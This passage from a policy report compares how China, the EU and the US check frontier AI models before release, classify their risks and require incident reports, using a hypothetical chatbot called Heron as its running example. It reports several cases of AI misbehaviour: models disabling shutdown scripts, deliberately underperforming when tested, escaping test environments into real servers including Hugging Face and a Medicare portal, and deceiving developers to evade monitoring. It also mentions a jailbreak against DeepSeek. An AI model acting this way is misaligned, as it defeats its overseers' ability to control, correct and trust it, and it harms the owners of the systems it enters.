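The AI Office could not punish anyone for ignoring these duties during the first year. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, notes that its enforcement powers took effect days after the first reported case of an AI agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation on its own.

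The AI Office can now demand information from a provider, demand access to a model to run its own tests, and require the provider to reduce a risk. It can also order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can impose the same fines as for a missing summary of training data. These powers let the EU do more than review a provider's documents. If Heron's report showed that the company had skipped a test, the AI Office could demand access to the model and run the test itself.

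The AI Office calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and says it may use its formal powers where dialogues are not enough. It held these dialogues with providers throughout the first year and planned to continue or intensify them after August. The one investigation the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin has reported concerns the public summaries of training data, not model safety.

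This cautious start has some advantages. A company will probably disclose an awkward test result more readily in a conversation than in an investigation, and a regulator with new powers has much to learn about how developers test their models. But outsiders cannot see what the companies said or agreed to change. The AI Office may also lack the resources to do more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

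### The United States: the old reporting duty

For 15 months the US had a pre-release duty that resembled the European one. Section 4.2 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training or planning to train the most powerful models. The companies had to describe the training, say who held the weights and how they were protected, and report the results of their red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

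The general threshold was ten times the EU's, and Heron falls between the two, so its developer would have had to notify the EU but not the US government. The texts were otherwise similar. Both used training compute as the trigger, applied during training, and called for the results of adversarial tests. Neither required developers to get government permission to release a model. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

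### Thirty days with the government

Section 3 of Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, replaced compute with a test of ability as the way to decide which models are covered. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and to set the score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, decides which models qualify. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the order gives this decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

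The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework, which has three stages in the Federal Register text. A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals.

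The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, and the public release could be later still. If Heron's developer wants partners to have the model a month before its public launch on 1 June, it would offer the government access in April. In May, a partner such as a bank or water company could use Heron to find and repair flaws in its own software before criminals had the same tool. An earlier draft of the order, which Trump did not sign, had a 90-day review period, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

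The company can easily estimate Heron's compute, but it can't work out the model's score on a benchmark the company isn't allowed to see. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this secrecy with the EU's public criteria. The benchmark is secret because attackers could learn from a published list of test tasks what the government considers possible, and developers could train their models to do badly on those tasks. But the secrecy also means that a developer has to ask the NSA whether the arrangement applies to it, and that other governments can't compare the American threshold with their own.

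### A framework nobody outside can read

The White House announced on Monday 3 August that it had finished the framework by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* cited an official as saying that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day.

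Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies at that meeting. The White House had no plans to publish the text, and five weeks later it still had not. On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies asked Trump to release it. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (ARI, 2026) objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to new models.

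The government could keep the benchmark classified and still publish how a company applies, how long each stage lasts, who sees the weights and what happens after a bad result. Some of this is already in the order, including the 30 days and the need to protect confidentiality and intellectual property. The unpublished details matter most to companies that were not at the meeting. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that critics fear the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

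### CAISI's agreements and the September accord

A civilian route already existed through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Under its previous name, the AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first. Officials wanted to understand the security implications of powerful models before they reached the market.

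These agreements let government testers look for problems early, but give them no power over what the developer does next. If CAISI found that Heron could break into a hospital network, the company could still release it on schedule. Most companies would probably delay, because the government would have a record that they knew about the danger.

In September 2026, the White House instead asked companies to check themselves. The companies' "morally binding" commitments are in a two-page document, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump published it on Truth Social with a page of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

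The accord describes four layers of control over frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (how far it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems or gain access in other unintended ways.
- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
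- An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The accord resembles the EU code more than the political differences between the US and the EU would suggest. Both expect outside experts to review a company's safety work, and both make senior management responsible for it. Zuckerberg has now promised Trump some of what Meta refused to promise the Commission. But an auditor under the accord examines whether the controls work, while an outside evaluator under the EU code tests the model itself. A company could have well-run controls and a dangerous model, or the reverse. The EU code also requires a report to a regulator, while the accord's reports go to a committee of the company's own board.

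The accord does not create a legal duty. Its text acknowledges that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms similarly. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Heron's developer did not sign the accord, so it has not made even a moral commitment to follow it.

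### The day before launch

By 31 May 2027, Heron's developer has dealt with three governments in three different ways.

| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A chatbot for the public | Training above 10^25 FLOP | The developer's choice to take part |
| First contact | Once the model is ready to test | Around the start of training | Before release to trusted partners |
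| What officials have | Security assessment, test questions, keyword list | Notification, framework, at least an interim report by launch | Access to the model, or nothing |
| Who has tested Heron | The company or a hired tester, then officials | The company and usually outside evaluators | Possibly the NSA or CAISI |
| Can officials stop the launch? | Yes, by withholding the filing number | They can order restrictions, but the launch needs no approval | Not under Order 14409 |

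The Commission heard about Heron first, perhaps a year before officials in Shanghai or Washington, but Chinese officials have the most control over its launch date. If the company took part, American officials may know the most about Heron's hacking capabilities; otherwise, they may know nothing about them.

The company could reuse little of its paperwork. One description of training data might satisfy both Chinese inspectors and the AI Office, but 2,000 Chinese test questions would do little to help the AI Office judge whether Heron can attack a power grid. The European model report would not help the Shanghai office decide whether the chatbot describes Chinese history acceptably. The three procedures have little in common beyond requiring tests before release.

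Updates would widen the gap. If the company made an important change to Heron in September, the Chinese standard would require a new in-house assessment. The EU code would require the company to update its model report if the change undermined its earlier reasons for thinking the model safe. Order 14409 doesn't mention updates, although a developer could presumably offer the new version for another review.

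### Does "voluntary" review bind in practice?

Several critics think the American review is voluntary in name only. Ropes & Gray's title refers to "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications", and a critic in Nolan's article speaks of a "licensing regime". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also argues that the administration has in effect begun to license models.

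Their best evidence is that in June 2026 the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to remove them from public access. The Center for American Progress calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. A public chatbot has users worldwide, so a company that can't serve foreigners may have to close the service to everyone, at least until it can tell which customers are foreign.

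Order 14409 doesn't prevent this. Section 3(c) states only that nothing "in this section" authorises a licensing requirement for new models, although it is often read as a ban on mandatory licensing. It doesn't remove the government's powers under other laws, and section 5 expressly preserves the legal authority of every agency. An official could therefore run a voluntary review under section 3 and restrict the same model under export law without contradicting the order.

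A developer that has watched this happen to a competitor has a strong reason to accept the government's invitation, since it may hope that officials who have already tested a model will be less likely to block it. Large developers also want federal contracts, and the framework lets participants help choose which companies get early access. A company like Anthropic or OpenAI can legally refuse to take part, but refusing could hurt its business.

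But this doesn't show that the review is mandatory. The government can sometimes use export controls to stop a release, which is different from requiring developers to submit every powerful model for testing. A developer that declined the review and heard nothing more would not have broken any rule. The restrictions on Anthropic also didn't permanently cover its whole product line, since the company has newer Fable models on the market. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders can't check whether it contains penalties, rewards or neither.

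The Chinese filing also has more force than its name suggests, but that force is more predictable than US pressure. Chinese companies know that they need a filing number, roughly which tests they have to pass, and that their competitors need a number too. US companies have to guess how officials would react if they refused, and the reaction may depend on who is in office or how well a company's chief executive gets on with the president. This pressure can change what a company does next month, but it gives another government very little to rely on, because nobody has written down what the US would be promising to continue.

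### Proposals for mandatory checks

Some members of Congress want to replace this pressure with a statute. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill drafted in July by Republican Jay Obernolte, would create federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. Its Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, argued in Nolan's article that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it, rather than in the national security apparatus.

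Congress could pass a law requiring frontier developers to assess risks and submit to outside testing. The law could also let the government block risky training, or make a developer wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Risk assessments and outside tests would bring American law close to Article 55 and the EU code. A power to block training and a compulsory wait would go further than any of the procedures above, none of which expressly lets officials stop a training run. A waiting period would address the in-house use of unreleased models, which release checks mostly miss. If Heron's developer never launched the chatbot and used the model in-house to design its successor, it would have nothing to file in China and no release date from which to count back 30 days in the US. The EU would at least know that Heron existed, because training triggers its rules.

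Critics would object that any such law protects the companies already in the lead. In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture" strategy. Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic already pays for a lot of safety testing and a legal duty would make its competitors pay too. Outside evaluators and waiting periods also cost a company with one model proportionally more than a company with ten.

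How much this objection matters depends on where Congress would set the threshold. If the law covered only frontier developers, a start-up that builds an app on someone else's model would have no new duties. The objection also applies to the administration's current approach. The administration discussed its framework with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft while smaller developers could not read it. A company will find it easier to shape the rules in its own favour in a private meeting than in a public debate over a bill.

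## The dangers each side tests for

Chinese testers mostly check whether a chatbot's answers are acceptable, while European and American tests of the most capable models mostly measure what someone could do with the model, or what it might do on its own. Heron, the hypothetical chatbot from the pre-release checks, could therefore pass its Chinese tests and still alarm European testers.

Hacking, Heron's strong point, shows the difference between testing content and testing capability. To test content, an assessor asks for attack code and passes Heron if it refuses. To test capability, an evaluator gives Heron a copy of a badly defended computer network and records how far it gets. The evaluator will usually try to bypass Heron's refusals first, because criminals would do the same.

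### The Chinese standard's 31 risks

China's output tests use a list of risks in an appendix to the national standard GB/T 45654-2025.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, region, sex, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright or trade secrets, unfair competition |
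| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, breach of privacy |
| Unsuitability for sensitive services | 2 | Gross errors or useless answers in medicine, finance or infrastructure |

The State Administration for Market Regulation text marks this appendix "for reference", but a company following the standard can't ignore it, because the 90% pass mark for a chatbot's answers depends on these 31 risks.

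No entry names weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of human control, though some entries would still cover dangerous answers. For example, instructions for making nerve gas would endanger people's health and would probably also fall under "other content prohibited by laws". But the company doesn't have to ask Heron about nerve gas. In a question bank of the minimum size, 850 of the 2,000 questions must cover the first two groups and 280 must cover the other three. The company can choose the remaining 870, so it could include hundreds of questions about hacking and pathogens or leave those topics out.

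Translation makes this harder to see from abroad. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The standard's own English title uses "security", while CSET's translators mostly chose "safety" because the text is more about accidents and unforeseen problems than deliberate sabotage. An American official reading either word could expect tests for cyberattacks.

### China's wider list

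TC260, the standards committee that also wrote the guides to AI labels, publishes a much broader list of risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework. It has issued a new version every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. Framework 2.0, from 2025, covered misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, abuse of open-source models, and loss of human control, and introduced a scheme for grading risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found that the risks covered had evolved significantly, but that the Communist Party's focus on "information content risks" was as strong as ever.

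TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) replaced that version on 14 September 2026. It gives more detail on what models do without being asked. Citing industry reports, TC260 describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems. The last example probably refers to the OpenAI models that escaped a hacking test in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

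In the new version, TC260 also warns of cyberattacks by AI itself, as well as by criminals using AI. It says an AI agent with a legitimate task could decide by itself to attack a computer system. In the preface, it adds that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and that people may lose the ability to predict and control where this leads.

The framework does not bind companies. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that it is guidance, but that regulators can use it as a standard when they judge a company. That gives it some practical effect, though less than the output tests have.

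### The EU's four systemic risks

Companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must assess four risks for every model with systemic risk:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: the model could make it much easier to carry out an attack, or make an attack much worse.
- Loss of control: people could lose the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
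- Cyber offence: the model could enable sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example on a power grid.
- Harmful manipulation: someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. Article 55 of the AI Act also binds companies that haven't signed, such as Meta. Those companies would struggle to leave out the four main risks, because recital 110 describes much the same dangers.

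Harmful manipulation looks closest to the Chinese list, which includes "false and harmful information", but the tests would differ. A Chinese assessor judges whether an individual answer is false or forbidden. A European evaluator would test how well Heron changes people's minds, perhaps over a long conversation, which Heron could do using only true statements. If Heron made a false claim about Chinese history, it would fail a Chinese test question, but the European evaluator would have little interest in the claim if it persuaded nobody.

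### What American officials look for

Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a dangerous biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has a wider remit. When the department renamed it in June 2025, it told the centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In 2024, CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, examining the model's abilities in biology, hacking and AI development, and how well its safeguards held up.

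CAISI also tests Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that a common jailbreak (a way to get around a model's refusals) made DeepSeek's R1-0528 comply with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. It also measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated Communist Party narratives. Chinese and American officials may therefore test the same chatbot on the same political subjects and want opposite answers.

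The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 sets similar priorities. It names cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons as possible risks of the most powerful systems, and asks CAISI to lead evaluations with developers. It also proposes that federally funded institutions buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, which would make it harder to build a pathogen even with a chatbot's help. The plan offers a research programme on AI control because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence, but it doesn't mention that people might lose control of AI altogether.

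### Danger by danger

The table compares the legal status of each subject. "Recommended" means that official guidance advises precautions but doesn't require them. In the EU, the duty to assess systemic risks is binding, though the list of four risks comes from a voluntary code.

| Danger | China | European Union | United States (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politically forbidden content | Binding ban, recommended tests | Not among the four risks | No general ban |
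| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Recommended precautions | Binding assessment | Voluntary tests, mainly biological and chemical |
| Cyberattacks | Recommended precautions | Binding assessment | Voluntary tests |
| Mass manipulation | Binding ban on false and harmful information, recommended tests | Binding assessment | Concern about foreign propaganda |
| Loss of control | Recommended precautions | Binding assessment | Research, and voluntary controls inside companies |

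All three governments name cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction as dangers of AI. Only the EU requires developers of the most capable models to assess these dangers, and only China has legally binding rules for the answers of almost every public chatbot. The American entry for loss of control contains only the research programme and the alignment monitoring that six companies promised in the September accord.

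### What counts as loss of control

The EU code defines loss of control by what people can no longer do, and lists possible sources, including deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and attempts to gain power. A provider therefore has to look for warning signs even while its engineers can still switch the model off.

In Chinese texts, the word *shikong* ("loss of control") covers a wider range of events. One TC260 principle uses it for the behaviour of AI agents, which could include an office assistant that deletes the wrong files. The same principle calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. TC260's first framework, in 2024, raised the possibility of a self-aware AI trying to seize power from people.

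No federal text in the US defines the term for developers. California's SB 53 comes closest. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, but only if that risks killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Suppose Heron disables a shutdown script during a test, and an engineer stops it by cutting the power. This fits TC260's description of unexpected autonomous behaviour. The EU code would require the developer to consider the result when assessing the risk of losing control. In California, the developer would have to ask whether the same behaviour could foreseeably contribute to a disaster of that size. Something went wrong by the standards of all three texts, but a promise to "prevent loss of control" would leave unclear whether this test had already broken that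 promise.

### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance under the name Qing Yuan. It states that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. It concludes that no country can manage such risks alone. The journal's website repeated the passage on 27 November in a shorter article about the challenges of governing AI.

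*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Carnegie's Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the post also notes that some people may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay doesn't call for slower development. The translation is also uncertain, because some Chinese readers understand *zhineng baofa*, the phrase for "intelligence explosion", more loosely as a burst of progress.

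The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Much of the rest is about poorer countries' lack of computing power, slow international negotiations, and unnamed countries that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs. The warning is therefore weak evidence of a new policy, but better evidence that Party writers can now discuss human extinction as a serious risk of AI. The idea was not new to Chinese officials. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), President Xi Jinping had called in July for measures to "forestall loss of control". MIRI campaigns against the development of superintelligence and collected such statements to show that China is open to cooperation, but these were Xi's own words in a public speech.

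### From concern to tests

In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its AI Safety Benchmark. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, calls this the benchmark's most comprehensive overhaul yet. But the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new subjects, and according to the newsletter it was unclear when the rest would follow. The first results covered AI agents that run on phones and other devices. The agents rarely produced harmful text but often failed to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks, a problem that a chatbot-style content test would have missed.

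In March TC260 set up a working group on AI safety. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants it to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. But TC260's priorities for 2026, which include agent safety, guardrails and humanlike chatbots, have no separate item on weapons or loss of control. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported on another state-led benchmark, which addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

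In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website (央广网), an official from a CAC technical centre said that China urgently needed routine professional testing to check models' safety guardrails and detect poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components. Another expert said that Framework 3.0 combines companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators.

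A law could make such checks mandatory. On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Two groups of legal scholars had already raised extreme risks in their work on a possible AI law. One, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants developers of foundation models to monitor and assess risks that could lead to catastrophe, including technical loss of control. By early December, these proposals had not led to a binding test for weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

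The best public evidence of Chinese testing comes from Zhou's laboratory. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assesses models for five risks, including cyber offence, persuasion, deception and self-replication. The laboratory uses "red line" for an unacceptable outcome and "yellow line" for a concrete scenario that could lead to one. In 2025 it found that no model had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. This work covers nearly the same risks as the EU code and shows that China has the expertise to test for them. Zhou now leads the group that drafts safety standards.

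It doesn't show that companies such as DeepSeek or Moonshot run similar tests before they release a model. An earlier issue of AI Safety in China reported that most coding models in one round of tests lacked safeguards against cyber misuse, and that a state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. China has nearly 1,000 large language models (Bloomberg Intelligence, cited in Thorbecke (2026), *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*), so one laboratory could not examine them all in depth.

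### Are the frameworks only signalling?

A sceptic would say that China's frameworks are for show, because China can warn about extinction without requiring any company to act. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interprets the yearly updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence over AI policy. The frameworks may also be useful in diplomacy. Framework 3.0 comes with a full English version, and its list of safety risks includes countries that use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. After the Hugging Face break-in, Zhong Yan wrote on *Qiushi*'s website that the United States pays too little attention to safety and that EU regulation holds back innovation, implying that China's approach gets the balance right.

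Beijing has also shown little interest in an American plan to slow down. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed pacing frontier development worldwide in September, the analyst Lian Jye Su said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) contrasts that refusal with the release of Framework 3.0 around the same time. The two positions are compatible, because a government can believe that AI might escape human control and still suspect that a foreign competitor's plan would leave it permanently behind.

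Chinese guidance sometimes becomes a national standard that companies have to take seriously. The current chatbot standard began as a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024, and it took effect as a national standard 21 months later. At that pace, a standard based on Framework 3.0 could arrive in mid-2028. But TC260 first listed loss of control as a risk in September 2024, and 27 months later there still seems to be no national standard with a test for it. Regulators moved much faster on political content, which they have policed for decades and know how to test.

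*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva security policy centre GCSP, argues that the major powers are beginning to agree on the catastrophic risks of AI despite their rivalry. That is true of the dangers they name, and it is a reason for officials to meet. If the CAC added a hacking or shutdown test to the filing for generative AI services, that would be much stronger evidence of a commitment.

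## Reporting serious incidents

Tests before release will not catch every problem, so some rules require companies to tell the authorities when an AI system has gone wrong. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted such a requirement for general-purpose AI. The EU requires reports of death, damage and other serious harm, while China's AI rules require reports of illegal content. The US has no general federal reporting requirement, though several states have passed their own. These differences matter for diplomacy because incident reporting is the overlap that American and Chinese officials took up in 2026.

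### The European Union: four kinds of harm

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
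- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "irreversible" excludes many disruptions. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) classifies a disruption as irreversible if, for example, engineers have to rebuild physical infrastructure or a hospital permanently loses patient records. If an AI system caused a three-hour blackout in a city and engineers then restored the power, the blackout might not count as an infrastructure incident. It would still be a serious incident if someone died because of it.

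The draft also interprets the part on fundamental rights as covering only significant, large-scale interference. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, so such a system could lead to an incident report.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator) of the country where it happened. The report is due as soon as the provider has established that its system probably caused the harm, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for an infrastructure disruption. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must also investigate, and until it has told the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could obscure the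 cause.

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but in practice it covers no systems until December 2027, when the first ones will count as high-risk. The European Union's 2026 amendment kept the article's deadlines but changed who receives some of the reports. A company that makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it will usually report to the AI Office, which then informs a national authority.

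Article 55 of the EU AI Act (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) already requires providers of models with systemic risk to document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The article doesn't set a deadline in days, but the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets deadlines for companies that have signed its Safety and Security chapter.

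| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights to an outside computer | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

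Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. A cybersecurity breach must be reported sooner than a death, which makes sense because an attack can spread while the company is still investigating. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks, and a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days of resolving the incident.

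The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make lawyers less nervous about filing early.

### China: illegal content and damaged networks

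Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures, a company that finds its service has produced illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting that content, remove it, correct the problem (for example, by training the model further), and report to the authorities. If the company finds a user doing something illegal with the service, it must warn the user or restrict, suspend or end the user's access. It must also keep records and report the user's conduct.

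The article sets no deadline in hours or days and no minimum level of harm. It covers only content and the conduct of users, so a single chatbot answer that incites separatism could require a report, but an AI agent wiping a hospital's files by mistake would not.

The hospital might have to report the loss itself. The CAC's National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures, which took effect on 1 November 2025, apply to network operators, a term that in Chinese law includes almost any organisation that runs a website or online service. Operators must report "relatively major" or worse incidents that damage networks or data, whatever the cause. A leak of more than a million people's personal information meets this standard, as does a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

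China's deadlines are much shorter than the EU's. Operators of critical infrastructure have at most one hour to tell their sector's regulator and the police. Central government bodies have two hours, and other operators have four hours to tell the CAC's provincial office. A full report is due within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

However, these rules mostly put the duty on the victim. If Heron, the hypothetical chatbot, broke into a Chinese bank, the bank would have to report the attack within hours. Heron's developer would have to report it under the same rules only if the incident also damaged its own network. The EU puts the duty on the developer, who is more likely to know that an AI model was responsible.

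### The United States: a clearinghouse and state laws

According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), no US federal law clearly requires companies to report "breakouts", in which AI agents escape a test environment or get into other people's systems.

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 told the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure taking part voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, checks the flaws that participants find, and helps distribute fixes, but it doesn't require participants to report incidents. If Heron found a flaw in a hospital's software and used it to break in, its developer could send the clearinghouse details of the flaw so that other hospitals could fix it, without having to mention the break-in.

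China's closest equivalent is compulsory. Rules from 2021 require companies that make network products to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days. Both governments therefore collect information about software flaws, but not to learn how AI systems behave.

American criminal law also gives developers little reason to report incidents. Section 4 of the order directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. But Fischer and Presta point out that the main computer crime statute requires proof of intentional access, and when an agent acts by itself, it is hard to identify a person who intended the access.

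California's SB 53 does create a duty. Since January 2026, developers of frontier models have had to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law counts four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
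- harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage)
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The clause on deception is unusual because it applies even when nobody has been hurt. The rest of the definition is narrower than the EU's, which includes serious damage well below $1 billion.

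New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 use essentially the same definition but shorten the deadline to 72 hours. Both take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta found that no breakout so far had clearly met the states' definition, so a faster deadline may not produce many more reports.

| Text | What requires a report | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority, or the AI Office for some providers | Officials must protect trade secrets under Article 78 |
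| AI Act, Article 55, with the code | Serious incident with a model that poses systemic risk | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | As for Article 73 |
| Interim Measures, Article 14 | Illegal content, or illegal use of a public service | Promptly | The relevant authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets |
| China's cybersecurity reporting rules | "Relatively major" or worse damage to networks or data | 1, 2 or 4 hours | Sector regulator and police, a government body's own cyber office, or the provincial CAC | Officials must protect trade secrets and personal information |
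| Order 14409, section 2(d) | Nothing, since companies share software flaws voluntarily | None | Clearinghouse led by the Treasury | The order sets no terms |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Office of Emergency Services, or an emergency authority | Reports are exempt from the state's public records law |

California's office will publish anonymous yearly totals from 2027, which will at least show whether companies are reporting anything.

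### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

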